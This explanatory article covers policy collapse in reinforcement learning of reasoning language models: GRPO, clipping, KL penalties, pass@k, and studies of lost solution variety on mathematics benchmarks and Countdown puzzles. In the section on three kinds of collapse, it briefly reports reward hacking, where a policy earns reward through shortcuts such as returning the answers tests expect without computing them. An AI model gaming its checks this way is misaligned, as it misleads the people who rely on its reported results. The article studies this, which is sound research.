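# Policy collapse and shortcuts in reinforcement learning of reasoning language models

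## How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model, and what can collapse

In policy collapse, a language model's output narrows during reinforcement learning to a few answers or a few ways of reaching them. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces and making high-scoring output more likely. Developers use it to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks that take many steps of reasoning, and the gains can be large. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University raised a model's score from near 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The same training can also leave a model with one way of solving a problem where it used to have several, or with a trick that earns a high score without doing the task.

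A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one. The model as a whole is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this in the standard terms of reinforcement learning, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. When only the outcome counts, the reward arrives at the last token, so a solution thousands of tokens long receives a single reward.

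In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier, usually a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs code against tests. Older methods used a second neural network trained to predict human preferences, and policies learned to score well with that network without doing better work. The DAPO paper gives this as the reason for using a rule that assigns a reward of 1 if the answer matches and −1 if it does not. Its researchers also rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer, because integers are easy to check. Since such a rule checks only the final answer, the reasoning affects the reward only through the answer it leads to.

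### The training loop

Most of the experiments in this field use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant of it. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), at first with a learned reward model; RLVR puts a verifier in its place. One round of training goes like this:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the current policy writes a group of complete outputs, called rollouts, for each prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 rollouts per prompt, DAPO 16.
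2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward.
3. The trainer compares each reward with the others in the same group. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. The trainer adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens from the rest less likely. The next round samples from the changed policy.

Because of that last step, the policy writes its own training data, and a method it has stopped using can no longer earn anything.

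The advantage formula is short. If r is a rollout's reward, m the mean reward of its group and s the group's standard deviation, then

A = (r − m) / s

If two of eight rollouts are correct, and the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 1.5. Dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, gives a variance of 1.5 / 8 = 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct rollout then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. DAPO's rewards of 1 and −1 would produce the same advantages as 1 and 0, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in the level and scale of the rewards.

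The rule also reinforces a correct rollout more strongly when fewer others in its group are correct. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, and if seven are, each gets only +0.38. The calculation ignores the method used to reach the answer. If one of the two correct rollouts above used algebra and the other used trial and error, both get +1.73. A rollout that reached the right answer through a wrong argument would get the same advantage, which applies to every token in it, including the mistaken steps.

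When all eight rollouts in a group are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the divisor.) A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time produces an all-correct group of eight about 66% of the time, and DAPO reports that the number of prompts with all-correct groups kept growing during training. DAPO therefore uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Adding dynamic sampling, the last of DAPO's changes, raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%.

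### Clipping and the KL penalty

Two devices limit how far the policy moves. Clipping comes from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed so that a trainer could make several updates from one batch of samples without wrecking the policy. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the policy now, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. For each token the trainer maximizes

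min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip holds ρ inside the range and ε is commonly 0.2. Suppose A is positive. Raising the token's probability pays until ρ reaches 1.2, and beyond that the objective is flat. If the probability has instead dropped to half, the minimum picks the unclipped term, and the pressure to restore it stays in force. Clipping thus takes away the profit from a large change in the favoured direction; it does not forbid the change. In Schulman and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, the average normalized score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty at all.

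Clipping has no effect on the first update on a batch, because ρ equals 1 for every token. DeepSeekMath made one update per batch and DAPO made sixteen, so clipping takes effect only in DAPO's setting. It also affects tokens unequally. With ε = 0.2, there is no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 past 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. The effect on entropy is discussed with the random-reward experiments.

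The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a fixed reference model, usually the model before training, over the whole run. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. In this case, it is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. An output that has become twice as likely contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. Trainers estimate the divergence from samples because they can't sum over all possible texts, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes. GRPO multiplies the estimate by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the training objective, leaving the rewards and advantages unchanged. DeepSeekMath set β to 0.04. The DAPO researchers dropped the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

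### Where the penalized objective leads

The objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution, and it is worth having because so many arguments about collapse start from it. Write ref(y) for the reference model's probability of an output y, and r(y) for its reward. The best possible policy is

p(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: multiply each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then renormalize. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the proof in a few lines. For any policy q, expected reward minus the penalty equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of q from p. The first term does not depend on q, and the second is smallest, at zero, when q is p.

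Suppose the reference model solves a problem by method A 20% of the time and by method B 5% of the time, and fails otherwise. With β = 0.25, the probability of each correct output is multiplied by exp(4), about 55, and that of each wrong output is unchanged. After renormalizing, A has 76%, B has 19% and failure has 5%. Method B is nearly four times as likely as before, but A is still four times as likely as B, and this ratio is the same for every β. As β shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong outputs filtered out, which here is 80% A and 20% B.

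GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the formula. They stress that equal rewards preserve the reference model's imbalance between solutions, and that unequal rewards can concentrate nearly all the probability on one solution. With β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the better solution's relative probability by exp(100). The second point is hard to dispute. But a strict right-or-wrong verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, and in that case "designed to mode collapse" is too strong. The optimum preserves whatever variety the reference model had among its correct solutions, so if B made up one in ten thousand of them before training, it still does afterward.

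So when training destroys variety that the reference model had, the cause must be some difference between the formula and the actual run. The run may omit the penalty. Dymetman points out that without it, a policy that always gives one correct answer scores the same as one that spreads over all of them, so nothing pulls a narrowed policy back. Sampling can also miss rare methods. If a method has probability 0.01, about 92% of groups of eight contain no example of it, and in those groups it gets no direct update, while its rivals may. Dymetman describes GRPO as optimizing precisely the penalized objective, but GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, clips, and averages over tokens, so real training can depart from the formula.

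### Entropy and pass@k

Researchers mostly watch for narrowing with two measurements. The first, policy entropy, measures how spread out the model's choice of next token is. At one position, it is the sum of −p ln p over the vocabulary, where p is each token's probability. Four tokens at 0.25 each give ln 4 ≈ 1.39, while one token at 0.97 and three at 0.01 each give 0.17. The model's overall policy entropy is the average over output positions and prompts, as in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026). Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that many common algorithms lower policy entropy during training. Policy entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which is not quite the same as uncertainty about which method to use on a problem.

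The other measurement, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator now in general use. Draw n rollouts, at least k of them, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-sized handfuls that contain no correct rollout. For the eight rollouts with two correct, pass@1 is 0.25, and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 0.68, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. A benchmark score is the average over problems. Their own code model, Codex, solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample each, and 70.2% with a hundred, so a single try can hide a good deal of what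 a model is able to produce.

### Three outcomes under one name

Papers call at least three different things collapse.

One kind of collapse is the loss of different ways to be correct. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* uses the term for a policy that settles on a small subset of outcomes although others are of comparable quality. Dymetman built a tiny example in which every probability can be computed. The outputs are strings of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string passes if its first and last digits match, so nine of the 27 strings pass. Dymetman deliberately restricted the policy so that its third digit could depend on the second but not on the first. As β fell, the share of passing strings rose to nearly 100%. The strings 000, 111 and 222 together held 97% of the probability at β = 0.2, and 000 alone held 97% at β = 0.1. A real language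 model doesn't have this restriction, since it can look back at everything it has written. However, a version that Dymetman trained without the restriction also collapsed at small β, even though it could represent the ideal spread exactly.

This policy is good enough for anyone who needs just one valid string, but losing alternatives can hurt performance on a benchmark. *The Choice of Divergence* describes a frequent pattern in RLVR in which pass@1 improves while pass@k gets worse. Losing alternatives on a problem the model already solves cannot cause this by itself, because the remaining method still passes. Pass@k falls when the remaining method fails on another problem that a lost method would have solved.

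In the second kind, the policy concentrates on a shortcut, a way of earning the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. For example, a program might earn a high reward by returning the answers the tests expect without computing them. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of runs on one or a few processors, reports a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The text can stay fluent, and the model may still do the task where the shortcut is unavailable.

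The third is degenerate output, with a loss of accuracy that anyone reading the text can see. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewarded a small model for its own confidence in several ways. One version drove it to overly brief answers, and two others drove it to pad its text with repetition. These were also shortcuts, since the rewards favored brevity and repetition, so the second and third outcomes can occur together, but they need not. The DAPO researchers found gibberish in overlong rollouts while entropy was rising, so the policy was spreading out as its text got worse.

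Another common phrase, "entropy collapse", describes only a drop in measured entropy and can apply to any of the three. In the DAPO researchers' first runs, entropy fell fast and some groups of rollouts became nearly identical, yet their plain GRPO baseline still rose from near zero to 30% on AIME. These runs show policy collapse in the sense that matters for comparing experiments, which is that the policy concentrates on a few outputs or strategies, whether or not accuracy falls.

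## Mathematics benchmarks: better on the first try, fewer problems solved in many tries

Pass@1 can rise during training while pass@k at large k falls. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how common this is by measuring pass@k for models before and after RLVR, with k ranging from 1 to as many as 1,024. The trained models solved more problems at small k. The base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries, and solved more problems at larger k.

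Yue and colleagues tested open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, along with trained versions that other groups had released, including the DAPO model. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 AIME. The base and trained versions of each model got the same sampling settings and the same prompt, which had no worked examples. Each model made 128 rollouts per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on the competition sets AIME and AMC. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. The base and trained models' curves also crossed on programming problems and on mathematics problems with pictures.

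### How the curves cross

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.05. After training, it solves six of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four. Training raises pass@1 from 0.05 to 0.54. With 64 tries, the base model reaches 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 0.96, while the trained model reaches only 0.6 because more tries don't help with the four problems it never solves. The base model scores higher with 18 or more tries.

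If the trained model still had a 0.01 probability of solving each of the four problems on each attempt, its pass@64 would be 0.79 and its pass@256 would be 0.97. So a gap at one value of k may mean that correct solutions have become rare but are still possible.

A base model with a thousand tries may guess some answers correctly, but guessing doesn't seem to explain why it overtakes the trained model. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, those with accuracy below 5%. The base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also removed the AIME problems that a model could occasionally get right without any reasoning, and the trend was similar on the remaining 18 of 30.

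One of their own training runs shows how this pattern develops. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
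| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Test accuracy made most of its gain in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell another 4.4. By the end of the run, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 test problems within 256 tries than it had at the start.

Lower randomness explains part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This suggests that the penalty may not preserve variety in practice, even though the formula for the penalized optimum gives reason to hope it would.

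Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning "remains bounded by that of the base model". Their lists of solved problems fit this conclusion. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of 51 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve. Yue and colleagues also claim that every reasoning path of the trained model already exists in the base model, but the evidence for this is weaker. They rely largely on the finding that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions, which they tested on two AIME problems with 16 solutions each.

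### Interference between problems

Why should gaining six problems cost the other four? All problems share one set of parameters, so an update on one problem changes the model's behaviour on the rest. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, write the effect down. Suppose the trainer updates on solution y to problem x, which has advantage A, with a small learning rate η. The log-probability of solution y′ to another problem x′ then changes by about

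η · K · A

where K is the dot product of two gradients, the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely and the direction that makes y′ more likely. If the directions agree, reinforcing y also helps y′. If they oppose each other, it hurts y′, and when y′ is correct Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference.

The damage falls mostly on problems the model rarely solves, because they produce few updates of their own. Most groups of rollouts on these problems contain no correct rollout, and such a group gives the policy no learning signal. Most updates therefore come from problems the model is already good at. As these updates lower success rates on the weaker problems, those problems produce even fewer updates. Nguyen and colleagues call this winner-take-all.

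They tested the idea on two Qwen2.5-Math models and a small Llama model, trained on about 40,000 problems. Averaged over four benchmarks, pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. Meanwhile, the trained policy gave less and less probability to correct solutions that the base model had written. Across pairs of checkpoints from the same run, larger drops in the log-probability of correct test solutions went with larger drops in pass@128. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that gives less probability to correct solutions will usually find fewer of them, whatever the cause.

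Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes reason by writing code and sometimes in ordinary language. At the start of training, language was more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on the Minerva benchmark. Because language earned more reward in training, the model moved steadily to language on Minerva as well, and its pass@k there fell.

Clipping did not prevent any of this, because it acts only on tokens in the training batch. Nguyen and colleagues found that the share of probability ratios outside the clipping range stayed steady on the training batch but kept growing on other problems.

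The proposed remedy, SELF, skips every problem that the model solves when it always picks its most probable next token. It also reverses the KL penalty, so that the model is penalized for giving low probability to answers the base model was likely to write. At the largest k tested (1,024 on AIME and 256 elsewhere), SELF beat the base model in nine of twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and GRPO did so in two. With the 7-billion-parameter model on Minerva, pass@256 was 66.9 for the base model, 60.7 after GRPO and 71.7 after SELF, and SELF's pass@1 was slightly higher than GRPO's. Because SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, it is unclear from these scores which change caused the gains.

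### Correct methods that the sample misses

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, start from the small number of rollouts. They group outputs into modes, meaning distinct ways of answering, and ask which policy would be best if the trainer took one finite group as the whole truth. The answer looks like the penalized optimum, except that each mode's advantage counts in proportion to how often the mode turned up:

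p(mode) = ref(mode) · exp( N·A / (βG) ) / Z

Here N is the number of times the mode appears in a group of G rollouts. For a mode that never appears, N is zero and the exponential is 1, so its new probability is ref/Z. If Z exceeds 1, every unsampled mode loses probability, including the correct ones.

In the earlier example, method A has a probability of 20%, method B 5% and failure 75%. Suppose a group of eight contains two rollouts by method A and six failures, and treat the failures as one mode. The advantages are +1.73 for A and −0.58 for failure. With β = 0.25, Z is 1.31, and the best policy for this group puts A at 86%, failure at 10% and B at 3.8%. With unlimited samples, B would have risen from 5% to 19%. Here it falls, although it is correct, because the group contains no B, as happens in about two groups in three. A single update moves the policy only part of the way, but repeated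 updates keep moving it in the same direction. Fan and colleagues prove that Z must exceed 1 once every sampled correct mode is more probable than every sampled wrong one, as on problems the model already handles well.

The competition described so far is between correct solutions to one problem, which the number puzzles in the next section measure directly. Fan and colleagues argue that the loss also spreads between problems, through what they call semantic coupling. Two problems that rest on the same theorem have similar gradients, so an update that favours method A on one also favours it on the other, and the model loses a method that only the second problem needs.

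They tested this on a toy classifier with four labels (Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese). They trained it only on Persian inputs and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian" as correct. In every setting, it eventually gave only one of the two answers, and which one depended on early luck in the sampling. Larger groups delayed this but didn't prevent it. The classifier also got worse at recognizing Siamese inputs, which it never saw in training. This happened faster when the two breeds had more similar features and when the groups were larger. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the classifier is much simpler than a language model with thousands of related mathematics problems.

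The remedy they tested most fully multiplies the advantage of each correct rollout by the number of wrong ones in its group. In a group of eight, the multiplier is seven if only one rollout is correct and one if seven are. For the Qwen3-14B model, average pass@8 over six benchmarks was 78.8, compared with 76.4 for GRPO and 77.0 for the best competing method. These results show that the change helps, but they do little to show that it stops the loss of coverage. Eight attempts are too few to show the crossing that Yue and colleagues usually found, the tables have no row for the base model, and each method reports its best checkpoint, which could hide damage late in a run.

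### Too much training on solved problems

A third explanation, from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), is that training keeps updating the model on problems it can already solve within many tries. If the model solves a problem with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. One success in eight rollouts suggests p = 1/8, at which pass@256 is 1 to within about one part in 10¹⁵. Further updates on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but they still narrow the policy. Chen and colleagues call such updates overtraining.

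A problem solved once in eight rollouts may have a p below 1/8, so they also average the slope over the values of p that are plausible given the eight rollouts. The expected benefit to pass@256 is 8.73 for a problem with no successes, 0.27 for one with a single success, and below 0.01 for one with two or more. About 97% of the total comes from problems with no successes, which standard GRPO ignores.

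Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. The share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues followed the same pattern, as most of the first-try gain came early in training and most of the loss over many tries came later.

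Chen and colleagues then ran separate versions of the training, each updating the model only on problems with a particular number of successes out of eight, such as zero, one, four or eight. Training only on problems with zero successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both harder benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes could lower it by progressively larger amounts. The gain from problems with zero successes is a little surprising, since there were no correct answers to imitate. But the training used a fixed reward of −1 for a wrong answer instead of GRPO's advantage, so the update made the sampled wrong answers less likely and left more probability for everything else.

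Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by its expected benefit and drops those with negligible benefit. Its pass@256 on Minerva was 81.1, compared with 80.9 for the base model and 72.4 for plain policy-gradient training. It matched the base model's 78.5 on OlympiadBench and was 0.4 points ahead on MATH-500. On AIME 2025 it gained 10 points, or three problems out of 30. So the method mostly prevents losses, but it slightly lowers pass@1. Stopping training after five passes also recovered part of the loss, with a similar drop in pass@1.

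These accounts are compatible, and the success of the remedies doesn't favor one over another, because all three remedies shift training toward problems the model finds hard. The experiment with separate success counts is the best evidence that updates on solved problems cause the decline. It doesn't show how an update on a solved problem makes the model worse at an unsolved one, which interference and coupling are meant to explain. The clearest example of this effect is the switch from code to natural language on Minerva.

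### Evidence that training can add abilities

A fall in pass@k reflects the net change in which problems a model can solve. If training makes ten new problems solvable but thirty others unsolvable, pass@k drops despite the ten gains. Chen and colleagues listed the problems that the base model failed to solve in all 256 tries and retested them after each pass of training. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, while the model stopped solving a larger number of others. Chance must explain some of these changes, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 tries 60% of the time. But Chen and colleagues are still right that a lower pass@k does not show that the model learned nothing new.

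Longer training might also overcome this limit. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps and named continued scaling as a possible solution. The ProRL paper reported that coverage can grow with its recipe for runs of thousands of steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a recipe of this type, which combines looser clipping, dynamic sampling and a KL penalty whose reference model the trainer periodically replaces. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Such gains could still come from making rare successes common, so they don't settle whether longer training expands coverage.

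*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's mathematics scores levelled off after 3,000 training steps and then got worse. When training continued from that point with 512 rollouts per prompt instead of 16, the scores rose again. The paper's explanation resembles Fan and colleagues' account of sampling. In a simplified model of a single update, sampled tokens always raise the total probability of correct tokens, while unsampled tokens can lower it. A token with probability 0.01 has an 85% chance of not being sampled in 16 draws, but only a 0.6% chance in 512. In the paper's simulation, no correct token lost probability when the groups of rollouts were large enough.

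The two papers disagree about how much larger groups help. In Fan and colleagues' classifier, larger groups only delayed the collapse, and they sped up the harm to the unseen breed. The BroRL simulation has only one prompt, so it cannot show harm to other prompts. Yue and colleagues' result falls in between. Increasing the number of rollouts from 8 to 32 improved pass@128, but the base model still scored higher.

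Other studies test whether the base model could already solve the problems that a model newly solves after training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong with its most probable answer before training and got right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. The study also found that 2,000 extra training steps beyond an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408 under a lenient grader that mostly discounts formatting, which it counts as a modest real gain. A model can also fail by running out of tokens before it answers, so *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. By that test, training mostly helps the model finish its answers and solve problems more reliably, and rarely extends what it can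 solve.

Larger gains in coverage have come from training with outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled each problem 256 times to find those at or just past the limit of what the model could solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then ran GRPO, and repeated the process for a total of three rounds. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found a small rise even with plain GRPO. A 1.7-billion-parameter model went from 57.8% to 60.0% on 90 AIME problems, a gain of two problems. The paper's teacher-guided method reached 70.0%. These results show that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, and that reinforcement learning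 can build on a teacher's help. They are poor evidence that reinforcement learning finds new methods unaided, because a teacher supplied the missing ones.

### When coverage grows and when it shrinks

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that allows both outcomes. In it, a policy first picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that work on the most training problems, with more weight on problems similar to the one being solved. As the KL penalty shrinks toward zero, only the best-supported strategies remain, in the same ratio to one another as before. If the base model used algebra 60% of the time, search 30% and geometry 10%, and geometry drops out, the trained model uses algebra 67% of the time and search 33%. It can then no longer solve a new problem that requires geometry.

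*Select and Improve* (2026), an experiment with synthetic arithmetic problems, shows that such selection can help. It fine-tuned some models on forward reasoning only, some on backward reasoning only, and some on a mixture. Before reinforcement learning, the mixed models chose between the two strategies at random, often wrongly, but training taught them to choose well. On harder problems, the forward-only models stopped improving at about 60% accuracy and the backward-only models at about 50%, because they had no other strategy to switch to.

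Cheng and colleagues derive conditions on a benchmark from the theory, assuming for simplicity that an answer is correct whenever its strategy is valid. N is the number of tries.

- Coverage shrinks if a fraction α of the problems have no valid strategy left after training, and the base model's success rate is at or below ln(4/α)/N on no more than α/4 of the problems. The base model then leads by more than α/2.
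- Coverage grows if the base model's success rate is at most 1/(4N) on a fraction α of the problems, and the trained model's is at or below ln(4/α)/N on no more than α/4. The trained model then leads by more than α/4.

In the ten-problem example, α is 0.4 and ln(4/0.4) is 2.3, so the threshold with 64 tries is 0.036. The base model's success rate of 0.05 is above this on every problem, so the theorem guarantees it a lead of more than 0.2. The actual lead is 0.36. If the base model's success rate had instead been below 0.004 on four of the ten problems, and training had raised all ten above 0.036, the trained model would lead by more than 0.1. Problems with a success rate near 1/N decide which model leads with N tries, but they hardly affect pass@1.

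This explains much of the conflict. Yue and colleagues mostly tested benchmarks where the base model could solve a large share of the problems given enough attempts, so training could add few solvable problems but could lose many. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and found the same pattern on AIME 2024. On BoxNet, a planning task at which the base model almost always failed, the same training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

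The theory cannot show whether training ever creates a strategy, because the library of strategies is fixed from the start. It does show that a rise in pass@k doesn't prove a new strategy appeared, nor a fall that none did. Cheng and colleagues looked for new strategies by having a language model sort solutions to 240 questions by approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach missing from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these approaches were probably available before training, since an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

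## Number puzzles with every solution known: which correct solutions disappear

A sample of 16 attempts can't show whether an approach is missing or merely rare. The number puzzle Countdown makes this easier to judge, because a program can list every valid solution in advance. The player must combine three or four given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using every number exactly once. From 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 make 24.

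Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, compared the complete list of valid solutions with those two models found as training went on. They trained the first model themselves, running PPO on Qwen2.5-3B with one rollout per prompt and no KL penalty. For the second, they used public checkpoints from a GRPO run on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B. Each checkpoint generated 320 rollouts per puzzle, on 150 held-out puzzles for PPO and 135 for GRPO. Solution coverage is the share of valid solutions that appeared in those rollouts, averaged over puzzles. Expressions that differ only in the order of a sum or product count as one solution. All figures are percentages.

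| Run and training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.5 | 41.6 | 18.9 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, pass@1 grew between five- and sixfold while coverage fell by two-thirds. (The paper's text gives the growth as "more than fiftyfold", which would fit a start at step 25.) Coverage had first more than tripled, so the loss is from a peak early in training. The final model still beats the base model at pass@256, unlike on the mathematics benchmarks, where trained models fall behind their base models. However, the base model's low scores are a poor measure of the arithmetic it could do, because it wrote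 fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format.

The loss from the peak is still large, and it affects puzzles that the model continues to solve. The PPO model solved 91 puzzles at step 50 and 58 of them at step 275. On those 58, pass@1 rose from 11.7% to 73.7% while coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. The model solved no new puzzles, and it never produced a readable answer to the other 33, even with 2,048 rollouts each. The token limit, rather than a loss of solutions, may explain these failures. Zhou and Li trained with a limit of 1,024 tokens but tested with 256, so some rollouts may have been cut off before finishing. But coverage also fell for the GRPO model, which they tested with 1,024 tokens.

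### Choosing an opening and finishing the calculation

Zhou and Li sorted the solutions into entrance families by their first number and first operation. The two solutions for 24 above both belong to the family "4 ×". A puzzle had 2.5 families on average. The probability of solving a puzzle through a given family is then a product:

P(solve through the family) = access × execution

Access is the probability that the model starts in that family, and execution is the probability that it reaches a valid solution from there. A model that opens with "4 ×" 2% of the time and then succeeds half the time will solve the puzzle that way in 1% of its rollouts. A drop in either probability could make the family's solutions disappear.

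To see which one did, Zhou and Li gave an early and a late checkpoint the same correct solutions, written by the solver, and compared the probabilities they assigned to each token. Under PPO, the log-probability of tokens before the first operator (the opening) fell by 4.50 nats on average, and that of later tokens fell by 0.28. (A drop of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.) Under GRPO, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71. The average drop per token was thus about 16 times as large in the opening under PPO and 11 times under GRPO, but these ratios overstate the contrast because the opening has far fewer tokens. Over a whole PPO solution, the opening lost 8.5 nats and the rest lost 3.1, so the opening accounted for about three-quarters of the drop.

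In a second test, the prompt ended with the opening of a solution, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and the model had to complete it. This raised the rate of valid solutions in the chosen family from 1.8% to 21.2% for the final PPO model and from 10.4% to 18.8% for the final GRPO model. Random arithmetic after the opening would have succeeded about 7% of the time on the PPO puzzles. The models had also become better at completing these solutions during training, since the same prompts gave rates of 11.3% at step 50 of the PPO run and 13.1% at step 25 of the GRPO run.

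The model could therefore still finish many of the solutions that it no longer started. This was clearest for 28 families that the PPO model used at step 50 but never used in 320 rollouts at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied the opening, the final model completed 52.9% of its attempts in these families. It completed only 8.7% in a broader set of 276 families whose solutions it never started on its own, so it was much less able to finish some unused solutions than others.

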